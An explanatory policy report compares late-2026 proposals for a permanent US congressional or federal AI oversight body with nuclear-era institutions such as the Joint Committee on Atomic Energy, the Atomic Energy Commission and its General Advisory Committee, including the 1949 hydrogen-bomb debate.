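# Proposals for a standing US council on AI: membership, funding and foreign liaison on nuclear-era models

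## What is proposed, and which nuclear-era bodies it looks back to

A standing AI council is a permanent federal body that mainly oversees artificial intelligence or advises on it. No existing part of the US government has authority over AI as a whole. In the autumn of 2026, several senators, former officials and policy institutes proposed new federal bodies to fill this role, most of them meant to be permanent. The proposers disagree about who would sit on such a body, whether it would have any power to compel, and whether it would belong to Congress or to the president. Some look back to the bodies that governed atomic energy after 1945.

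The election of 3 November gave these plans a chance they had not had before. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). In exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Support for rules extends well beyond Democrats. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI systems, and 74 per cent did not trust the people who lead AI companies.

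Some AI company leaders also want rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have all been at odds with President Trump, who resists more government oversight, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, complained in a reply to Amodei on X that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians, Newsweek reported. This danger is usually called capture, the tendency of an overseer to take on the interests of those it oversees, and a permanent council would be exposed to it for many years.

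Most of the plans would put the new body inside Congress. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a bipartisan committee of both chambers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) of 1946. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reports this alongside her call to halt work on the most advanced models. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, also proposed a joint committee. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, adds that he would revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a research staff that served Congress until it lost its funding in 1995. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had already asked in September for a bipartisan select committee of the Senate alone, as Keith reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan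 Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026). Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested much the same in a letter of 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, by the Center for American Progress, makes the narrowest case, tying a joint committee to one danger, AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems.

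Two other plans would involve people outside Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a much lighter body, a temporary commission made up of congressional committee leaders, former officials, outside experts, and people from public interest groups and companies, including AI developers. It would have six months to produce a first report. Baird was until recently an adviser to the secretary of commerce.

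### Advice, oversight and regulation

The companies at issue are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable AI models. A model is the trained system underneath a product such as ChatGPT.

A public body can advise officials about such a company, oversee it, or regulate it, and the proposals do not always distinguish between the three. Officials are free to ignore advice. Oversight in Congress means calling witnesses, demanding documents and challenging budgets. A committee with those powers can badly embarrass a company, but it cannot order the company to withdraw a model. Regulation means binding rules with penalties. The Sanders-Casar bill proposes strict regulation. It would ban superintelligence permanently, halt the most advanced work until the new department had written its rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison,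 Cappelletti reported.

Slotkin (2026) wants her proposed committee to have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry." Only the full House and Senate can pass laws, so she presumably means legislative authority, the power to take up bills and send them to the floor. Even that would be a lot to ask for a joint committee. The JCAE was the only permanent joint committee in modern times to have it, according to *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff.

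A standing body continues until somebody abolishes it, so it can build up a staff and institutional memory, while a temporary one reports and dissolves. A body's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. Select committees often have a time limit, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence has operated since 1976. The names of Luján's and Hickenlooper's committees therefore don't mean that either would have to be temporary.

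Congress can create a body of its own without the president's approval. One chamber can set up a select committee by its own resolution, and both chambers can set up a joint committee by concurrent resolution, though a determined Senate minority can stall either by refusing to end debate. A new department needs a law, which Trump could veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all 100 vote. In his letter, Hickenlooper put the Democrats' possible total at 56. So the new majority could plausibly create a committee against Trump's wishes, but a regulator would need either his signature or the votes of many Republicans.

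An executive agency is run by the president's appointees, and its staff report their findings to them. Members of a congressional committee do not answer to the president, but they have no laboratory or inspectors and depend on other people for information.

### What exists already

The nearest thing to a federal AI overseer today is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration announced it in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. In September 2026, Trump ordered every agency to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). CAISI now also appears as CAISSI, the Center for Advancing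 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

CAISI can test models, publish what it finds and help to write technical standards. In January 2026 Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairman of a House science subcommittee, praised its assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and called the center a hub for technical expertise inside the government (*Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*). But CAISI has no power to make a company hand over a model, to delay a release or to impose a fine. Baird points out that NIST builds standards by consensus and is not a regulator. The White House's framework for testing frontier models is voluntary. Officials finished it in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News reported on it the following month in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

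CAISI, the government's main AI tester, has also become less independent. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report in The Information, a technology news site. According to the same article, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited two White House officials to help manage the center about six months earlier. An Associated Press investigation in November, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). None of this required an act of Congress,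 which probably helps explain why so many of the new plans begin in the legislature.

Congress's own efforts so far have been temporary. In 2018 it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body of outside experts that issued its final report in 2021 and then closed. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, held the AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from executives, researchers and advocates. These meetings led to a "roadmap" of priorities in 2024. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had objected at the time, argue that Schumer made a serious mistake by doing so much of this work in private.

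House leaders instead formed a bipartisan task force in early 2024, with twelve members from each party and Obernolte as chair. The task force could study and recommend, but it could not send a bill to the floor. It reported in December 2024 and ended with that Congress. *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), a summary by the Computing Research Association, lists the task force's principles, including an "incremental approach" and support for sectoral regulation, in which the agency already responsible for medicines or aircraft also handles AI in medicines or aircraft. Both parties' appointees supported this approach at the time, and it is close to the opposite of a single council for AI.

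Attitudes have shifted since, but the House has not yet gone far beyond the task force. Newsweek reported that Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran are launching an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is a voluntary group of members with no authority to summon anyone. In the Senate, Democrats were still debating in late November how best to set guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

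### The bodies that oversaw the atom

People who invoke the nuclear precedent have at least six bodies to choose from.

| Body | Dates | Members | Answered to | What it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Committee | 1945 | Eight officials and science administrators | The secretary of war and, through him, the president | Nothing on its own; it recommended how to use the bomb and how to control atomic energy after the war |
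| Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) | 1947–1975 | Five civilians, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate | The president, with the JCAE watching | How to run the weapons plants and laboratories; later, which private reactors got licences |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) | 1946–1977 | Nine senators and nine representatives | The two chambers of Congress | Which atomic energy bills went to the floor |
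| General Advisory Committee (GAC) | From 1947 | Nine scientists and engineers from outside the government | The AEC | Nothing binding; it advised on research, materials and production |
| Military Liaison Committee | From 1946 | Representatives of the armed services | The service secretaries | Nothing on its own; it could take disputes over military uses to the secretaries, who could go to the president |
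| President's Science Advisory Committee | 1957–1973 | Scientists and engineers, mostly from universities and industry | The president | Nothing binding; it advised on missiles, arms control and science policy |

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, formed the first of these bodies, the Interim Committee, in May 1945, three months before Hiroshima. He had Truman's approval and chaired it himself. The other members were an aide of Stimson's, one official each from the Navy and the State Department, three of the men who ran wartime science, and James Byrnes as Truman's personal representative. Four physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised it. On 1 June the committee agreed to recommend that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Ralph Bard, the Navy official, later dissented over the lack of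 a warning. No committee member sat in Congress. Byrnes had served in both chambers but was a private citizen by then, and only a few members of Congress knew that the bomb existed. Stimson called the committee "interim" because he expected Congress to want a permanent body of its own design once the bomb became public knowledge.

Congress did not adopt the design that the War Department had prepared. The department's draft, known as the May-Johnson bill after its sponsors, reached Congress on 3 October 1945. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would have created a powerful commission closely tied to the military. Senators immediately disagreed over which committee should receive the bill, and several feared that sending it to Military Affairs would signal that atomic energy was only a weapon. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb also campaigned against the bill,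 so its failure cannot be blamed on the Interim Committee's membership alone. Still, Congress had played no part in planning the arrangement and felt little obligation to accept it.

Later that October the Senate set up a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, and McMahon's rival bill became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act put civilians in charge and gave the new AEC ownership of the country's fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. It also created a legal category of secrets, "restricted data," for information about weapons and nuclear materials. The same act set up three of the bodies that worked alongside the AEC, each with a narrow job that made sense because the others existed: the GAC advised the AEC, the Military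 Liaison Committee represented the armed services, and the JCAE oversaw the AEC for Congress.

This is why "the nuclear model" means different things to different people, as it already did in 1945. According to the Congressional Research Service, McMahon introduced a bill on 6 September 1945 for a board of executive officials to deal with atomic power, and on the same day Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican from Michigan, proposed a joint committee of Congress to study it. Slotkin has taken up Vandenberg's idea of a joint committee. For his nuclear comparison, Sanders told Cappelletti about Ronald Reagan sitting down with Mikhail Gorbachev to work out a treaty. Baird cites the 9/11 Commission instead of a nuclear precedent, though the commission recommended in 2004 that Congress consider a joint committee for intelligence modelled on the JCAE, which Congress did not take up.

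Borrowing only one part of the 1946 arrangement also changes what that part can do. The JCAE oversaw a single agency, which owned the plutonium, the plants and most of the laboratories. Slotkin's committee would have to watch both CAISI and the handful of private companies that own the models.

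## A joint committee of Congress

People who have studied the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) often call it the most powerful committee in the history of Congress, but the law that created it shows little of that power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the committee only a few short provisions, and the Congressional Research Service found that members barely discussed them on the floor of either chamber. The act did not say whether a senator or a representative would chair the committee, or how its bills would reach the floor. The committee settled these questions through practice over the next 15 years. Anyone who wants to copy it therefore has to choose between the committee as the act described it and the much stronger one it had become by about 1960.

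### Seats, staff and secrets

The act gave each chamber nine seats, of which no party could hold more than five. A party that controlled both chambers therefore got at most ten of the 18 seats, however large its majorities. Motions passed by a simple majority of the 18, with no separate count by chamber.

Those numbers would produce an evenly split committee whenever one party controlled the Senate and the other the House. Each party would have five seats from the chamber it controlled and four from the other, so every party-line vote would be a tie. This never happened from 1946 to 1977 because the same party always held both chambers. Since then voters have split them repeatedly, most recently from 2023 to 2025. An AI committee with the 1946 numbers would start with a Democratic majority of ten to eight, and could be deadlocked two years later.

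Party leaders filled the JCAE with senior figures, among them Lyndon Johnson, Henry Jackson and Albert Gore Sr. By custom they included some members of the armed services and foreign relations committees. Members could take a seat without giving up another committee, and few left. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, joined in 1946 and became chairman in 1961. Only senators held the chair until 1953, after which it alternated between the chambers with each new Congress.

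The JCAE's staff was unusually large, averaging about 20 people. A law passed the same summer, in 1946, limited most standing committees to four professional and six clerical employees, but the JCAE could hire as many experts as it thought necessary and set their pay. The staff worked in three loose groups, for military, civilian and legal matters. The committee could also borrow people and facilities from the agency it oversaw, which helped its members understand the programme but made the two bodies less distinct.

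Much of the committee's work took place in closed session. It was the only body in Congress with access to much of the restricted data, and from 1954 it could also classify information that originated within the committee. Members of Congress outside the committee could be refused such information. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years and also sat on Foreign Relations, yet the military would not tell his subcommittee where the United States kept its atomic weapons overseas. He joined the JCAE in 1971 partly to learn where they were.

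The 1946 act also required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The word "currently" was important because most committees learn about a decision after an agency has made it. The JCAE insisted on hearing about matters while they were still open, so it often helped decide them. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to supply any atomic energy information the committee requested.

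Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) from 1953 to 1958, withheld some information from the committee despite the legal requirement to keep it informed. He also advised President Eisenhower, and he argued that this advice was confidential. Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat, led the committee's side of the dispute, which lasted for years. Strauss declined another term in 1958. The committee's senators held the confirmation hearings for AEC commissioners, and they approved his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency.

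Still, the duty had the force of law, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the AEC might have ignored the same words in a resolution. This is a problem for the 2026 plans, because a concurrent resolution could create a joint committee without President Trump's agreement but would not bind the executive branch. Requiring CAISI or the Defense Department to report would take a law, which Trump could veto. Without such a law, the committee could still issue subpoenas if its founding resolution allowed them, but subpoenas are most useful when the committee already knows what to ask for.

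### From an AEC report to a law

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which dealt with the cost of nuclear accidents, shows how the committee worked. Companies had told the committee that they would not build large reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them. In March 1957 the AEC sent the committee a study estimating that a major accident could, in the worst case, cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers were willing to cover about $60 million per reactor.

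The committee held hearings, and two of its members, Anderson in the Senate and Melvin Price of Illinois in the House, sponsored the legislation. Both bills went to the committee, which approved a plan for the government to cover up to $500 million of damage beyond the private insurance. The plan capped total liability at the private insurance plus the government's share. Eisenhower signed it into law on 2 September 1957, less than six months after the AEC had sent its study.

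The AEC's annual authorization bills, which permitted its programmes, followed a still more regular procedure. The committee's chair and its senior member from the other party jointly introduced the administration's proposal as a courtesy. After hearings, the committee rewrote it as a new bill and sent identical reports to the House and the Senate within days of each other. The chamber that voted second usually adopted the first chamber's text, or the two settled their differences in a brief exchange of amendments.

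When the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, they often appoint a conference committee to negotiate a common text. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the annual AEC bills needed one, and even then the negotiators for both chambers came from the JCAE. The JCAE's members also tried hard to agree before they reported anything. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, said in 1960 that members published separate views only when they had a fairly fundamental disagreement.

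This was fast, but the other 500 or so members of Congress usually saw one finished proposal instead of two competing ones. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal concluded in their 1961 study of the committee that it and the executive branch settled many important questions by negotiation, with little public debate. The Congressional Research Service relies on that study for much of its account of the committee.

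### Twelve committees for one bill

AI legislation today is spread across too many committees. In September 2025 Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced H.R. 5388, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act. It would set up a national framework for AI and temporarily block many state AI laws. The House referred the bill to twelve of its roughly 20 committees.

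Under House rules, the Speaker refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it and normally names one as the lead. The others may consider only the provisions within their own jurisdiction. A bill referred to twelve committees need not go through twelve full reviews, because committees often waive their turn in an exchange of letters and House leaders can bring a bill to the floor without waiting for every committee. But each referral gives a committee chair bargaining power, and a bill that the leadership isn't pushing can easily sit in committee until it expires at the end of the Congress.

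The 1946 act gave the JCAE every bill in either chamber "relating primarily to" atomic energy. If a joint committee had existed in 2025 with the same jurisdiction over AI bills, H.R. 5388 would have had one referral. One chair would have scheduled the hearings, one staff would have drafted the changes, and 18 members would have voted on the result. The committee could also have reported the same text to the Senate. Without a joint committee, a senator would have to introduce a companion bill and start again before another committee. If both chambers passed the joint committee's text unchanged, they would not need a conference.

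Floor votes would be as hard to win as before. A Senate minority could still stall the bill, and members who had lost their say in committee might well try to regain it by offering amendments. The JCAE rarely faced this problem. Few members of Congress in the 1950s knew or cared much about atomic energy, so members tended to accept what the committee sent them.

"Primarily" would also be much harder to apply to AI. The parliamentarians, who advise each chamber on referrals, would constantly have to decide questions such as whether a bill about hiring software is primarily about AI or employment. A narrow reading would give the joint committee little beyond bills about frontier models, while a broad one would give it a share of almost every other committee's work. Atomic energy was easier to separate from other subjects in 1946 because the government owned nearly all of it.

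A Senate-only committee would not help H.R. 5388 in the House. Multiple referral is largely a House problem, because the Senate normally refers a bill to the single committee with the strongest claim to its main subject. The case for a Senate select committee therefore has to rest on other benefits, such as expertise or sustained attention.

### The plans of 2026

Another senator, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to both parties' Senate leaders before the election to ask for a select committee that would start work with the new Congress. The committee would have bipartisan leadership and membership and the power to issue subpoenas, according to his office in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had chaired the House task force on AI, told Axios (2025) in February 2025 that he was pushing for a select committee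 in the House.

| Plan | Chambers | Power to report bills | Permanent or temporary | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCAE, for comparison | Both | Yes | Permanent | All civilian and military atomic energy |
| Slotkin | Both | Yes, on the most natural reading of "full power to pass laws" | Modelled on a permanent committee; her announcement gives no term | AI safety and oversight of the industry |
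| Van Hollen | Both | It would develop legislation; Giella mentions no power to report it | No term in Giella's account | The full range of AI's challenges, while existing committees do the oversight |
| Center for American Progress | Both | Depends on the measure that creates it | Select committees usually have an end date | Automated AI research and development |
| Luján | Senate | Depends on the resolution that creates it | Depends on the same resolution | Coordinating AI policy |
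| Hickenlooper | Senate | Unspecified | Unspecified | Helping the Senate keep pace with AI, alongside existing committees |
| Gallego | Senate | Legislative recommendations | Starts with the new Congress in January 2027 | National security, jobs, children, privacy, elections, energy and other effects of AI |

Hickenlooper's plan is the vaguest of these. In a letter of 19 November, Hickenlooper (2026) asks the Senate's Democratic leaders only to "consider" a select committee with adequate "power and resources," and does not specify its seats, term or authority over bills. The letter is about the contest for majority leader, so he may have meant to open a discussion rather than describe a committee. Slotkin is definite about power but does not say how many seats there would be or how the parties would divide them. Giella's account of Van Hollen's plan also gives no number of seats.

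Of the features in the table, power over bills differs most among the plans. A committee that can only recommend legislation has to find members to introduce it, and in the House the resulting bill goes to the same committees that received H.R. 5388. Slotkin's committee could avoid this, but Gallego's could not, and Van Hollen's could do so only if the chambers gave it the power to report the legislation it wrote. A committee without that power could still gain influence through hearings and subpoenas.

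The Center for American Progress proposes a joint *select* committee, a form that Congress has used for urgent and limited jobs. In 2011 Congress set one up to cut the federal deficit, with twelve members, six from each chamber and six from each party. It promised the committee a quick vote on its plan, with no amendments allowed, but the members never agreed on a plan and the committee closed within months. Such a procedure can prevent the usual delays only after members reach a deal. The narrow subject of the center's proposal might make a deal easier, because no committee has a decades-old claim to automated AI research, and both Van Hollen and Hickenlooper are already open to banning at least some of it.

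### Overseer or promoter

The most serious charge against the JCAE is that it promoted the industry it was supposed to watch. Its members openly favoured nuclear power, and Green and Rosenthal considered a shared "sense of mission" the essence of the committee. It was fairly passive in its first three years, but from late 1949 it pressed a cautious AEC to expand, and in the mid-1950s it tried to speed up civilian nuclear power. One political scientist credited it with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals.

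The committee was often keener than the AEC, which makes this an odd kind of capture, since the usual worry is that an agency or a company will gradually win over its overseer. The committee and the AEC did become very close. Hosmer complained in 1960 that he could not always tell which policy decisions were the committee's and which were the AEC's. When Symington joined in 1971, he was shocked by how well the committee got on with the AEC and the Pentagon, and by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry."

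The Price-Anderson Act is evidence for both sides. The committee was warned that an accident could kill thousands of people, and its main response was to limit what the companies would have to pay. But the act also made safety reviews more open. In 1956 the AEC's safety advisers had doubted whether a reactor planned near Detroit could operate safely. The AEC allowed construction to begin anyway and refused to release the advisers' letter. Anderson, furious, got provisions into the 1957 act that made the advisers' reports public and required a public hearing on every application for a power reactor. So the committee could be a tough overseer, at least when the AEC had kept something from it.

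The JCAE is also accused of resisting the creation of the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. It had a motive, since President Nixon's plan moved responsibility for setting general limits on radiation in the environment from the AEC to the new agency. But the accusation adds little to the case against the committee, because the Congressional Research Service describes the committee's conflicts at length and mentions no fight over the EPA.

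By the early 1970s, groups worried about reactor safety were arguing that nobody could both promote and regulate nuclear power. Their target was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but the argument applied equally to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Some of the committee's own members began to have doubts, and some wanted to turn it into a joint committee on energy in general. In 1974 Congress split the AEC into a regulator and a research agency. The House also gave its Interior Committee the job of reviewing civilian nuclear energy, which ended the joint committee's monopoly in that area. In January 1977 the House's Democratic majority stripped the joint committee of its power over legislation, and on 5 August the two chambers abolished it.

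The rule of five seats out of nine did not prevent any of this, because it stops one party from dominating a committee, and on nuclear power both parties' members agreed. An AI committee could go the same way if, for instance, its members saw their job as beating China and treated safety as a cause of delay. It could also adopt the opposite mission of slowing AI down. Slotkin proposes her committee alongside a pause in the most advanced AI development, and a panel full of senators who agreed with her would be no more neutral than the JCAE was. The JCAE's seats also went to people who wanted them and then stayed for decades. Term limits would be one remedy, though the committee would lose some of the expertise that made it effective.

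### The attempt to revive it in 2004

In 2004, 27 years after the JCAE was abolished, the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional." It recommended that Congress create either a joint intelligence committee modelled on the JCAE or a committee in each chamber with power over both programmes and money. That September, senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have barred that Congress from adjourning until it had adopted one of the two options.

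Congress did not create the joint committee. The Senate's leaders had appointed a working group of 22 senators to study the commission's ideas, and on 9 October the Senate adopted changes to its committees that did not include a joint one. Neither chamber included one in its intelligence bill that autumn. The Congressional Research Service does not report the senators' reasons. One may have been that the working group included the chairs of the Senate committees on intelligence, armed services, appropriations, foreign relations and governmental affairs, all of whom stood to lose jurisdiction. Chuck Schumer, now the Democratic leader, was also in the group.

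The service also gave reasons to doubt that the model would work again, and several apply to AI. The JCAE had benefited from the indifference of most members of Congress, but by 2004 nearly all members had strong views on terrorism, and in 2026 they face voters worried about AI. The executive branch of the 1950s had rarely challenged the committee's claim to help make policy effectively, but later presidents might resist much harder. In 1983 the Supreme Court also ruled out the legislative veto, one of the JCAE's favourite tools.

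Its strongest evidence concerns the phrase "fully and currently informed", which gave the JCAE much of its information. The House and the Senate copied the phrase exactly when they set up their separate intelligence committees in the 1970s. Both committees therefore had the JCAE's right to information on paper, yet the 9/11 Commission still found their oversight dysfunctional. The JCAE also had other advantages, including a large staff, control over what other members could learn, and senators prepared to block a nominee. Slotkin's committee could copy the words and still learn little. CAISI cannot compel companies, so it can tell Congress only what it knows itself.

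### The committees that already exist

Any committee with real power over AI would take work from committees that handle parts of it now. Their objection is that they already know their fields and have staff, while a new committee would need time to become effective. Schumer seems to be working through the existing committees. His spokesperson told Giella that he had been working for months with incoming Democratic committee chairs on an AI agenda, so that they could "hit the ground running" in January. The House task force's preference for sectoral regulation also suggests leaving the work with existing committees.

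Committees raised the same objection to the JCAE. In 1945 the Truman administration's allies in the House let Vandenberg's plan for a joint committee die because they wanted to keep atomic energy in the standing committees that Democrats controlled. The House Appropriations Committee later saw the JCAE as an "irresponsible newcomer," and the two were on bad terms for years.

Van Hollen answers that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate, so Congress needs one place where members can look at the whole subject and hear from a range of experts. He also thinks the present arrangement is far too slow, comparing the Senate to a glacier beside a rushing stream. He would leave oversight with the existing committees and strengthen it. Hickenlooper likewise says a select committee could "complement" the others.

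These answers make a new committee easier for the chairs to accept but give up most of the JCAE's powers. If the existing committees keep their bills, the next bill like H.R. 5388 will again go to a dozen of them. Chairs whose committees lose bills will fight the plan, and a candidate for majority leader needs their votes. That probably helps explain why Van Hollen's version is gentler than Slotkin's, although she supports him for leader. In late November a public tally had 16 senators for Schumer, six for Van Hollen and about 31 undecided or unclear, Giella reported.

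The JCAE's founders partly addressed other committees' loss of jurisdiction through its membership. Alben Barkley, the Senate majority leader in 1945, wanted the Senate's special committee on atomic energy to draw its members from the committees that might claim the subject, and the JCAE later followed a similar custom. Some members whose committees had lost jurisdiction regained it by sitting on the new one. An AI committee could do the same, but 18 seats would have to be spread thinly across all the committees with a claim.

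In 2004, the Congressional Research Service suggested a compromise in which the House and Senate intelligence committees could work together every year on a few tasks, such as writing the annual intelligence bill, while remaining separate committees. They had investigated the 9/11 attacks this way in 2002. A similar arrangement for AI would need no new committee and would let every committee chair keep their position. But the 9/11 inquiry involved only two committees, while H.R. 5388 alone went to twelve in the House, and somebody would need the authority to convene them and their Senate counterparts.

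## A committee of experts advising the executive branch

A joint committee on AI would be short of expertise, because few people who understand the most capable models work for Congress. In 1946 Congress brought outside scientists into the executive branch by creating the General Advisory Committee (GAC) to the AEC. Its members included some of the best physicists alive, and they saw secrets that most members of Congress never did. President Truman still rejected their advice on the biggest question the AEC put to them, which was whether to pursue an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb.

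### Nine part-time advisers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the committee nine members, whom the president chose "from civilian life" without needing the Senate's consent. Terms lasted six years, but three of the first nine ended after two years and another three after four, so a president normally had three seats to fill every two years. The members picked their own chairman, and at their first meeting, in January 1947, they chose J. Robert Oppenheimer. They had to meet at least four times a year and received $50 a day plus expenses.

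The AEC's commissioners earned at least $15,000 a year and could not hold any other job, but GAC members kept their outside jobs. James Conant was president of Harvard, Lee DuBridge ran the California Institute of Technology, and Oliver Buckley ran Bell Telephone Laboratories. Bell was part of AT&T, which took over the management of the Sandia weapons laboratory for the AEC in November 1949. In Section 163 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Congress exempted GAC members from several criminal laws on conflicts of interest, except where they were paid over a matter that directly involved the AEC.

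Buckley, Conant and colleagues (1952) pointed out in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* that the 1946 act did not specify how members of the General Advisory Committee (GAC) should get their information or decide which issues to take up. Unlike the GAC, the Military Liaison Committee had rights to information and appeal under the same section of the act, which required the AEC to keep it fully informed of military matters and allowed its officers to appeal AEC decisions to a higher authority.

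In practice the AEC told its advisers a great deal. The General Advisory Committee (GAC) had met 17 times by October 1949 and 42 times by November 1954, well above the legal minimum. The minutes of the 42nd meeting (General Advisory Committee, 1954) list sessions on civilian power, a school for reactor engineers, and how to interpret Soviet weapons tests. But this depended on the AEC's goodwill, and the GAC had no power to make decisions.

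### The report against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and several other physicists wanted the United States to respond by building the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". This far more powerful weapon would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Lewis Strauss, then one of the five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), agreed. The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee (GAC) whether to begin an all-out effort to build it.

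Eight of the nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. They heard from General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; George Kennan of the State Department; the AEC's head of intelligence; and the physicists Hans Bethe and Robert Serber. Glenn Seaborg, the ninth member, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of such an effort but could not conclude that the country should not make it. The report mentioned his absence but not his opinion.

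The General Advisory Committee (1949) did not object to nuclear weapons as such. The opening part of its report asked the AEC to study how to produce more fissionable material and urged it to do more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. All eight members agreed on a technical assessment of the Super. They judged that only a full test could show whether a design worked, but that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. Once ignition was solved, the bomb could be as large as anyone could deliver, because deuterium was cheap. A bomb that an aircraft could carry might devastate hundreds of square miles.

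None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme. They also agreed that the government should declassify enough about the Super for a public statement of policy. They disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the weapon, and set out their reasons in two annexes.

Conant, Buckley, DuBridge, Oppenheimer, Hartley Rowe and Cyril Smith wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the hydrogen bomb. "We believe a super bomb should never be produced," they wrote. Its explosive power had no natural upper limit, so it might become a weapon of genocide, and they thought this danger wholly outweighed any military advantage. They were not sure that the Soviet Union would have one within ten years. If it did, they argued, an American programme would not have deterred it, and the United States could respond to an attack about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs. They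 also thought the United States could set an example of limits on war by not building the weapon.

Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used even stronger language, calling the Super "an evil thing considered in any light," but their policy was more conditional. They wanted Truman to declare that starting such a programme was wrong, and to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to develop the weapon. They argued that a pledge could work without inspectors because existing instruments would very probably detect a test. Their proposal left the government more room to build the bomb if Moscow refused.

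The AEC's commissioners could not agree either. They normally decided on new weapons themselves after consulting the Defense Department, but they referred this decision to Truman in a November memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, 1949), with the GAC's advice attached. Chairman David Lilienthal and commissioners Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the weapon at that time. Smyth, a physicist, argued that a refusal would be easier to reverse than a full-speed programme. Strauss and Gordon Dean preferred to approach Moscow secretly about international controls first, and to build the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed.

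Other people were also pressing Truman. The commissioners warned him that members of the JCAE had just returned from the laboratories eager for an immediate programme. The Joint Chiefs complained to the secretary of defense that the scientists had exceeded their jurisdiction by suggesting strategic policy, according to the encyclopedia entry *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. The Chiefs expected the Soviet Union to pursue the weapon whatever the United States did.

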